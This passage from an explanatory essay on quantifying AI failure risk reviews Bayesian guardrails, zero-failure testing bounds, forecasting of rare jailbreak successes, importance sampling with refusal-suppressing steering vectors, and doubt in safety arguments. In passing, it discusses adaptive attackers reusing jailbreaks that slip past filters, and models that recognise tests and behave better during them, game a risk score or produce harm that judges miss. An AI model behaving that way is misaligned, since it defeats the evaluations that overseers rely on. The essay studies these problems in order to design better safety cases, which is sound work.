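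Developers who do test for misuse often use a fixed list of known attacks, which takes little effort and makes results comparable. Suppose a filter blocks 999 of the 1,000 attacks on such a list. An adaptive attacker, who changes tactics in response to the defence, looks for a prompt like the one that got through and then uses it every time. The 0.1% failure rate from the test doesn't predict that attacker's success rate. Attackers also make η change over time, because once they discover a weakness that testers left out, they will switch to it.

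Safety cases also often assume that test prompts resemble real ones. They needn't match exactly. If no kind of query is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, provided the model behaves the same way in both. But no multiple covers queries that the test omitted entirely, and their share of real traffic has to go into η. (If the model recognises tests and behaves better during them, that adds to the doubt δ instead.)

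### Keeping only the more plausible theories

Some proposals for safe AI truncate a list of theories about how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The guardrail has a list of such theories, each of which gives a probability that the action causes harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the guardrail updates to a posterior probability based on how well the theory predicts what the agent observes.

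If the guardrail relied on the most pessimistic of all the theories, it would block nearly everything, because almost any action is deadly under at least one theory on a long list. The guardrail therefore drops implausible theories. It ranks all the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and those ranked above it.

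Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. By the theorem, if α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest value given by any retained theory, for any proposed action. This holds even if the kind of data the agent sees keeps changing.

The proof works by showing that the true theory stays on the list. Observations come from the true theory, so they rarely lower its posterior probability by much. More exactly, the inverse of that probability doesn't rise on average, so it has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, like a gambler's stake in a fair casino. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true theory's posterior never falls below δp, which is greater than α. Since the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory always passes the test for staying on the list, and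 the highest value on the list is at least as high as the true one.

Four invented theories show how much depends on α:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 1% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops D, and the highest remaining value is 1%. This bound is meant to be cautious, but it is lower than the probability-weighted average over all four theories, which is 1.11%. D accounts for 81% of that average. With α = 0.005, the guardrail keeps D, and the bound rises to 90%.

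The theorem rarely justifies an α as large as 0.05. For 90% confidence, that would require the true theory's prior, p, to be above 50%. If p is one in a million, 99.9% confidence requires an α below 10⁻⁹. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the developer has to assume a minimum for p. If the true theory was never on the list, p is zero and no α is small enough, so δ covers only the risk of dropping a true theory that was on the list.

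The guardrail also needs a limit C on the harm probability of any action it approves. Over n actions, the chance of at least one harm is at most nC + δ, which includes C for every action but δ only once for the whole run.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At C = 0.1, even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions, because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of at least one. For large α, the bound held more often than the theorem requires when averaged over all actions, but it was usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion. A reviewer should therefore ask how often such a bound holds for dangerous actions.

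Finding the retained theories is much harder than estimating posterior probabilities. A learned estimate will also contain errors, which the agent might learn to exploit.

### From the true theory to a trained predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to estimate the average over all theories, weighted by posterior probability, without dropping any of them. The system is "disinterested" in that training never rewards it for the effects its predictions have on the world. A guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated probability of a specified harm by too much. In the example with four theories, D would keep its 1% weight, and the estimated probability of harm would be 1.11%. But if D were true, the real probability would be 90%, and averaging doesn't guarantee against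 such an underestimate.

The new theorem is about the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a set amount compared with never answering. The theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The paper sorts predictors into groups with similar training scores. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any group. For example, if R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

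The proof takes a few lines of algebra once we assume that C_bad is finite, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. They expect R_shell to be tiny because a major harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

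The inequality for η implies that a number that small gives almost no information about total risk, because the excluded risks are so much larger. The argument leaves out misuse, hostile queries and honest mistakes that don't require coordination, such as a wrong answer about a drug interaction, which can kill a patient.

The measure of danger has also changed. The 2024 theorem bounds harm under the true theory, provided that theory is among the candidates considered, whereas the 2026 theorem uses the posterior average. Bengio and colleagues say the 2026 theorem doesn't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. It also assumes that silence is safe, which may be wrong for a user in a crisis.

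A separate risk limit for the whole deployment is an improvement for a system used at massive scale, but the theorem doesn't show that limiting the risk of each prediction keeps the total within the deployment limit. Bengio and colleagues note that the risks of many acceptable releases could add up, and they leave a running risk budget to future work.

To keep the logarithm of the odds finite, the method also truncates small probabilities, replacing any below a chosen floor with the floor itself. If the floor were one in a million, and a release raised the chance of a catastrophe from almost zero to one in ten million, the method would record no increase. A billion such releases a day would mean 100 expected catastrophes a day. The developer can choose a lower floor, but the predictor must then estimate such small probabilities accurately.

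### A reviewer's checks

A reviewer can start by asking for a list of every exclusion, with its estimated probability and its worst consequence. Here is such a list for the assistant, with invented shares. The operator has reserved 0.01 of its 0.1 severe failures a year for each of the known exclusions:

| Exclusion | Share of queries (η) | Queries a year | Worst consequence | Highest tolerable failure rate |
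|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages nobody on the team reads | 10⁻⁸ | 3,650 | Fatal medical advice | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Deliberate misuse | 10⁻⁶ | 365,000 | A weapon that kills thousands | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Queries with images, if the tests used only text | 10⁻³ | 365 million | Misreading a medicine label | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Failures nobody has thought of | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None can be set |

The last column shows how much the operator is claiming about each group without evidence. For misuse, even the tolerable rate may be too high, because it counts an incident that kills thousands as one failure. When the safety argument excludes something on the grounds that another document covers it, the reviewer should read that document, since two teams can each assume the other is responsible.

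The next check is Nordhaus's test of moving each cut-off to see whether the decision changes. For the Bayesian guardrail, that means lowering α, which in the example raised the bound from 1% to 90%. If the decision keeps changing, the people making the safety argument have to defend the cut-off as carefully as any other claim.

The team may still be able to bound a risk that it can't model. Drouin and colleagues describe starting with the worst credible outcome and making the analysis more realistic only if necessary. For a fire, analysts first assume that it destroys everything in the room and that nobody puts it out. If the plant is safe even then, they can stop. Drouin and colleagues warn that piling up pessimistic assumptions can hide the real sources of risk, so the team should keep bounded items separate from estimated ones in the final total.

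The original 10⁻⁸ is too large to ignore, because in the worst case all 3,650 queries a year in the unreadable languages end in severe failures. Dealing with this properly would take little effort. The operator can shrink the group by making the assistant refuse queries in those languages. If its language detector misses 1% of them, about 37 a year get through. To stay within 0.01 failures a year, at most one in 3,650 of the queries that get through may fail. With a translator's help, the team could support that with 95% confidence by running about 11,000 representative test queries without a failure.

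### When truncation is harmless

The best defence of truncation is Adler's argument for ignoring small probabilities, which is that nobody could finish an analysis otherwise. Leaving something out can even make a safety case more honest, if the alternative is to invent a probability for it.

Truncation does no harm when the excluded cases can't change the decision. This is clearest when their total probability, η, multiplied by the exposure, is within the risk limit even if every one of them fails. If it exceeds the limit, the operator needs evidence about how often the excluded cases fail and how many people they could hurt. Either way, the estimate of η has to stay accurate in use. It won't if attackers can seek out the excluded cases, or if those cases share a cause with failures that the model treats as independent.

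An estimate of η covers only exclusions that somebody has identified. For the rest, Drouin and colleagues rely on methods outside the calculation, such as safety margins. Similarly, an AI operator can limit what the system can do and monitor what happens after release.

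## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

After the operator has dealt with every exclusion on its list, it still needs evidence that the assistant fails on fewer than 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ of the remaining queries. The simplest evidence is a long test with no failures.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction ε of queries. The chance that it gets through N random test queries without a failure is (1 − ε)ᴺ, or about e^(−Nε), which drops to 5% when Nε = 3. A tester who sees no failures in N queries can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 3/N. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/N. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that handles 4,602 demands without a failure, so its testers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand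 in 1,000.

The 3/N rule gives the earlier figures for the assistant, 11 trillion random queries or 110 million hazardous ones. Each is 30 years' worth, because 3 divided by the operator's limit of 0.1 failures a year is 30. A limit of r failures a year requires a failure-free test equal to 3/r years of use, no matter how many queries the system receives each year.

A good system can easily fail such a test. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the threshold has only a 5% chance of passing, and one whose rate is a tenth of the threshold has a 74% chance.

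### The judge and the sample

Bishop and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes a perfect judge, one that reports a failure if and only if there is one. For a chatbot, the judge is usually another AI model. If it misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/N. If it never detects one kind of failure, such as a subtly wrong dose, no amount of testing can show how often that kind occurs. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in a million would also raise 11 million false alarms over the 11 trillion answers, and people would have to check them.

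Doubts about the judge and about whether the test queries match real ones add to δ. Bishop and colleagues say that quantifying these doubts will probably require expert judgement.

In the early 1990s, by their account, the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger reliability claim. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence. The assistant's operator would need a similarly independent backup to relax its own threshold, and it would have to relax it far more than tenfold.

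### What two papers concluded about testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

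Testing a language model takes less time because a company can run many copies at once. The bigger problem is the cost of running and judging 30 years' worth of answers. The company would also have to repeat the tests for each new model.

Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) explains that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it reduces the failure rate less. In the command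 and control system they examined, raising the average time between failures 3.7-fold took 12 times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out requires running the software for a long time again.

Another shortcut is to combine safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 hazardous queries, and a filter misses 1 in 10,000 dangerous answers in a separate test. If these failures are independent, the combined rate is 10⁻⁸, which meets the threshold of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ for hazardous queries. But a request disguised well enough to get past the assistant's safeguards may also produce an answer that gets past the filter. If the filter misses 1 in 100 of the dangerous answers the assistant actually gives, the combined rate is 10⁻⁶, about 37 times the threshold. A joint test on 100,000 hazardous queries would probably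 not reveal this, because the assistant would give only about ten dangerous answers and the filter would probably catch them all.

Butler and Finelli warn against assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Although such experiments can disprove independence, they can't confirm it at failure rates too low to observe.

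Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. If the assistant went a year without a severe failure, this formula would give it a 50% chance of another such year and a 9% chance of another ten. Such an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to expect a 50% chance of a billion more.

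Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a development method's track record, proofs of correctness and redundant designs. A method that has worked ten times out of ten has, by the same kind of reasoning, an 11 in 12 chance of working next time. Proofs apply to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining these sources helps, but not enough, and they concluded that no method existed for validating such low failure rates in complex software.

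Strong prior evidence reduces the testing required. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how many miles a self-driving car must cover without a fatality to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. The standard method requires 275 million miles. If engineers are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human, 69 million are enough. If they are 10% confident, they need 476 million, because the paper's method assumes the worst case consistent with their belief. If the operator were 90% confident that the assistant is 100 times better than its threshold, it would still need about 2.8 trillion queries, or seven and a half years of traffic, and would have to explain where the 90% came from.

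### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was a failure, so a near miss counts the same as a perfectly safe answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use this discarded information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. A prompt's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every answer in a test is harmless, some prompts will have a higher p than others.

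The next step is to convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which stretches out the scale. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score then falls linearly as the score rises, among the highest scores. These conditions come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the highest flood in a century.

The forecaster then takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, fits a line to them and extends it. If the evaluation set has 1,000 prompts, the top score represents roughly the riskiest prompt in 1,000. The extended line gives a score for the riskiest prompt in a million, and reversing the formula turns that score back into a probability.

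Here is an invented example. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so it has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. A straight line in the scores means that it shrinks by the same factor with each further step:

| Rarity of prompt | Elicitation probability | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
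| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last column shows roughly how much each level of rarity adds to the average failure rate. Most of the risk comes from prompts too rare to appear in a test of 1,000. A forecaster can use the same line to estimate the worst prompt in a deployment, the share of prompts above some danger level, and, with the formula for unequal queries, the chance of at least one failure.

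Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests would elicit a harmful response. They did this for two Claude models and the base models behind them. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This measure leaves out every other wording of the same instructions.

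The straight-line forecast, which uses only the ten highest scores, had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal distribution fitted to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal.

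These results are good for a method that takes so little compute, but the misses were large. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer with a telltale keyword as a success. The forecast was right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed on more than half of attempts.

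Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a year of the assistant's traffic means extrapolating by a factor of 365 million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because billions are only slightly further on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolated reliability applies here, since nobody can check that the line stays straight where there are no data. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt.

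### When a rare kind of prompt is missing

The invented example could also include a new kind of prompt, perhaps a jailbreak in an unusual format, that makes up 1 prompt in 100,000 and succeeds half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the line is unchanged and predicts a 1.7% failure probability for the riskiest prompt in 100,000, when the true figure is about 50%. These prompts would cause almost four times as many failures as all the others combined.

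Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that the forecast's error includes a term for kinds of prompt missing from the data, which always makes the forecast too low. A second term comes from the shape of the tail and can push the forecast either way. The third comes from random noise in the ten highest scores and usually makes the forecast slightly too high. More careful line-fitting can correct the average effect of the noise, but not the error from missing kinds of prompt.

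A test of the method on real prompts used those marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The behaviour to forecast was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

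This seems to conflict with the 34% that Jones and colleagues found. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all their requests for a given substance from a single instruction, so the evaluation sets were unlikely to miss a whole kind of request. Real users are more varied, so an operator should expect results closer to those on WildChat.

To improve the forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "evaluation" part and a large "deployment" part. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation part, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. Training could also reduce the error by making the model as dangerous as predicted, and in one early run the highest probability of failure rose from 0.11 to more than 0.5. To discourage this, they let a prompt's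 score influence training only when that would lower the score.

The method was tested in two artificial settings, designed so that evaluation sets usually lacked the riskiest kind of task. In the first, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Training with the method cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. In the second, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for simply training the agent to do better. Because these are squared errors, the factors of 60 and 14 correspond to errors about 8 and 4 times smaller.

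On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts at training ruined the model's replies. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

The method has so far worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the assistant would be. Schwarzer and Niekum also caution that training on a risk score can make the score unreliable, because the model may learn to lower it without becoming safer. In the password game, for example, the model could leak the password later in its reply. They checked more than 8,000 longer replies from each of the larger models and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before. But they tested only kinds of prompt that also appeared in training, and a developer can't train on a kind of jailbreak they don't know exists.

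### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling is an old statistical technique for rare events. The tester samples from a changed version of the system that fails often, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for the change. If p(x) is the probability that the real model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the changed model does, the estimate from N answers is

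(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the harmful answers.

Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts, and an unsafe version gives it once in ten. Each occurrence from the unsafe version is given a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵. In 1,000 attempts the unsafe version gives the answer about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the real model's rate. Finding a few examples by sampling from the real model would probably have taken more than a million attempts.

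*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed this problem for language models and compared two methods. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead a small model to produce a particular rare word. The second fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates it. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

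*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers. The samples come from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations so that it is less likely to refuse. This method gives estimates similar to those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

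The same study shows that checking a single answer per prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. When the team sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request can matter even more. For one insulting request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ when another model rephrased the request without trying to break the safeguards.

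The 5 × 10⁻¹² estimate is doubtful, because the brute-force check used 10,000 samples and could not have detected anything so rare. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a typical run can give an estimate that is far too low. If half the risk comes from a style of answer that the unsafe version gives only once in a million attempts, a run of 1,000 samples will almost always miss it. The average is right only because the rare runs that include such an answer give it an enormous weight.

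Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the riskiest prompt in a new set, with good results, but this test was much easier than a real deployment. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both sets. The new set was also little more than twice the size of the old one.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) checked several methods on small models at rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton had already measured the true rates for these models with about 4 billion samples. Importance sampling over inputs often found no instances of the rarest events and so estimated their rate as zero. An existing method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activations never gave an estimate of zero, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for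 the rarest events.

Their own method splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target word, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If it keeps one in ten each round and reaches the target after nine rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. These estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

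The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored mistakes. When they penalised high and low estimates about equally, their own method usually scored best. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, the method that tends to overestimate scored best. The second kind of scoring suits a safety case, since an estimate that is too low can lead to the release of a dangerous system. But a tendency to overestimate on small models doesn't guarantee an overestimate, so the result should not be treated as an upper bound.

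### A bound in the wrong direction

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. The bound needs no confidence level. The model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every word, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. The method searches the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When the text on a branch becomes harmful, the method adds that branch's probability to a running total. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm because it includes only some of the harmful answers.

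For a request to Llama 3.2 3B about making an explosive, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the estimated probability of one was zero, with a 95% confidence upper bound of 4.9%. Using the same small number of words or word fragments, about 1,000, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 5.95 × 10⁻⁷. The upper bound is about 80,000 times the lower bound. For a differently worded request to Phi-4, the lower bound was 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper bound 26%.

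The new bound can therefore refute a safety claim but never support one. If people sent the first request to the assistant a million times a year, and the assistant had the same lower bound, the operator should expect at least 0.6 harmful answers. That would exceed the operator's whole yearly limit if each counted as a severe failure. A lower bound near zero could mean that the model is safe or that the search missed its harmful answers.

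The judge also determines what counts as "harmful". In three of the four experiments, it counted any answer that contained a word from a short list. The bound is certain for that definition, but an answer can name an ingredient without helping anyone make a bomb.

### Which figure a safety case may quote

| Method | Main assumptions | Cost | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test without failures | Test queries match real ones, and the judge misses nothing | 3/ε queries for 95% confidence | Too high for a very safe system |
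| Line through the highest scores | The line stays straight, and no kind of prompt is missing | Hundreds or thousands of prompts, with a probability for each | Either way, but too low if a risky kind is missing |
| Importance sampling | The unsafe version fails in the same ways as the real model | Hundreds of samples per prompt, and access to the model's weights | Usually too low when it misses a way of failing |
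| Recombined activations | The pieces are independent of each other | Access to the model's internal activations | Too high in tests on small models |
| Tree search | The judge is right | About an hour on one processor per experiment | Never above the true rate |

Only the first row gives an upper limit with a stated confidence, so only that figure can serve as ε in a certificate without further argument. Suppose the operator runs 10 million random queries without a severe failure. It can then quote ε = 3 × 10⁻⁷, which would allow about 110,000 severe failures a year. If it runs 10 million hazardous queries instead, the same bound would allow 1.1 failures a year from those queries, about eleven times the limit. This result is much more useful, provided the operator can show that the other queries are harmless. To close the remaining factor of eleven, the operator needs more testing or evidence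 about the design, and it should state in the safety case which it is using.

Forecasts and importance sampling are better suited to finding problems. If a forecast exceeds the limit, the operator has good reason to hold the release. If it is below the limit, the safety case can cite it as supporting evidence, along with how far it extrapolates and how accurate earlier forecasts of the same length were. A lower bound that exceeds the limit belongs in the safety case even if the other figures look good.

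All of these methods fail if the model can recognise a test and behaves better during it. Suppose it recognises 99% of test queries. Ten million clean answers then count as only 100,000, and the correct upper bound rises from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Making this correction requires knowing what fraction of the tests the model recognises. Elicitation probabilities from recognisable prompts will also be too low, so the line fitted to them will be wrong. Importance sampling can also fail because, as Angell and colleagues note, a capable misaligned model may produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't detect. A lower bound from the tree search still holds for the exact input tested, but the same request may be far more dangerous in a real conversation.

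A model can recognise a test only from its input, so testers can make recognition harder by replaying real conversations in full, including the operator's instructions and any attached files. Testing agents this way is difficult because the tester also has to imitate live websites, other software and the people who reply.

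## Allowing for error in the safety argument and releasing in stages

Every test of the assistant relies on premises, for example that the test queries resemble real ones and that the judge catches every failure. The doubt δ allows for the chance that one of them is false. An operator who has any doubt can't quote the bound ε as the probability of failure. Software engineers have worked out what the operator can quote instead, and how much a cautious release can improve it.

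### From a bound and a doubt to one probability

Suppose an expert is 1 − δ confident that a system fails on at most a fraction ε of its uses, and has nothing to add. Bishop and colleagues asked what probability of failure on the next use this expert can defend. The expert may privately think that the rate is far below ε, or only slightly above it if the bound is false. But the expert hasn't claimed either, so a cautious reader has to assume the worst belief that fits the claim. That belief gives a probability of 1 − δ to a failure rate of exactly ε, and a probability of δ to a system that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next use is then

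(1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 = ε + δ − εδ.

When ε and δ are both small, this is almost exactly their sum.

Engineers who are 99% confident of a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ can defend a rate of only about 0.01 under the formula. Some make the common mistake of treating a rate below 10⁻³ as certain on this basis, when the rate they can defend is ten times worse. To defend 10⁻³ from a bound of 10⁻⁴, they would need 99.91% confidence.

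As with the assistant's certificate, the result can't fall below δ however small ε is, so developers need to reduce δ as well. After the dispute over the Sizewell B reactor, members of a British study group suggested a companion to the ALARP principle: developers would have to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in their safety claims. Nobody had taken up the suggestion by 2011, when Bishop and colleagues published their formula.

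### How bad a false claim could be

Few people believe that a system would fail every time if its safety claim were false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, therefore let the expert add a fallback, b, which is a failure rate that the system won't exceed even if the main claim is wrong. The probability of failure on the next use is then at most

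(1 − δ) × ε + δ × b.

If a safety argument gives 99% confidence that the risk is at most 10⁻⁹, and the risk is assumed to be 10⁻³ if the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the claimed bound.

An expert can also add intermediate claims. Suppose the expert is 90% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ even if the main claim is false, and relies on 10⁻³ only if both claims are false. The result improves from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁶. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend finding realistic values for δ and b by studying how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of such history, but AI has very little.

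With δ = 10⁻³ and a limit of 0.1 expected severe failures a year, the assistant may cause at most 100 severe failures in a year in which the safety case is wrong. Those 100 failures would use up the whole limit and correspond to a fallback of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per query. The argument for the fallback must also hold despite the mistake that invalidated the main claim. For example, a second test with the same judge wouldn't help if the judge caused the mistake.

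Worst cases like these may be too pessimistic to be useful. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, note that complex systems sometimes fail on their first use, as the Ariane 5 rocket did, but that anyone who planned on such a failure rate would reject systems that are probably reliable. Bishop and colleagues concede that their formula is too conservative to be practical when it rests on prior beliefs alone.

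Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an extreme case. An assessor states only a confidence in one bound, then sees the software succeed many times and fail once. In the worst case, the probability that the software will handle its future uses without failure is zero, however many times it has succeeded. This is because the assessor's statement allows the software to be either perfect or almost certain to fail, and the single failure rules out perfection. Salako and Muhammad argue that the objection that this is too conservative is misguided, because the method assumes only what the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. The result is zero because the assessor has not yet given a reason to expect anything better.

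This is a good reply as long as nobody mistakes the worst case for a forecast. An operator who finds the result absurd usually has a reason, and can include that reason in the safety case as a fallback claim for others to check.

### Flawed arguments about improbable catastrophes

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the same reasoning on scientific reports about global catastrophes. A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

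P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful work is wrong. One statistical model estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. Neither figure comes from safety arguments, but both suggest that a δ far below 10⁻³ needs a special justification.

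Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in an argument's background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 involved a mistake in the model. The designers understood the physics but left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An AI safety case can go wrong in the same three ways. Its theory might be that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, its model a particular mix of test queries, and its calculation a script that counts the failures.

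Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. An older American collider, the RHIC, shows how a safety argument can go wrong. An analysis that formed a key part of the RHIC's safety report put the risk of creating a kind of matter that could consume the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but if it hadn't survived, nobody would be around to notice. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

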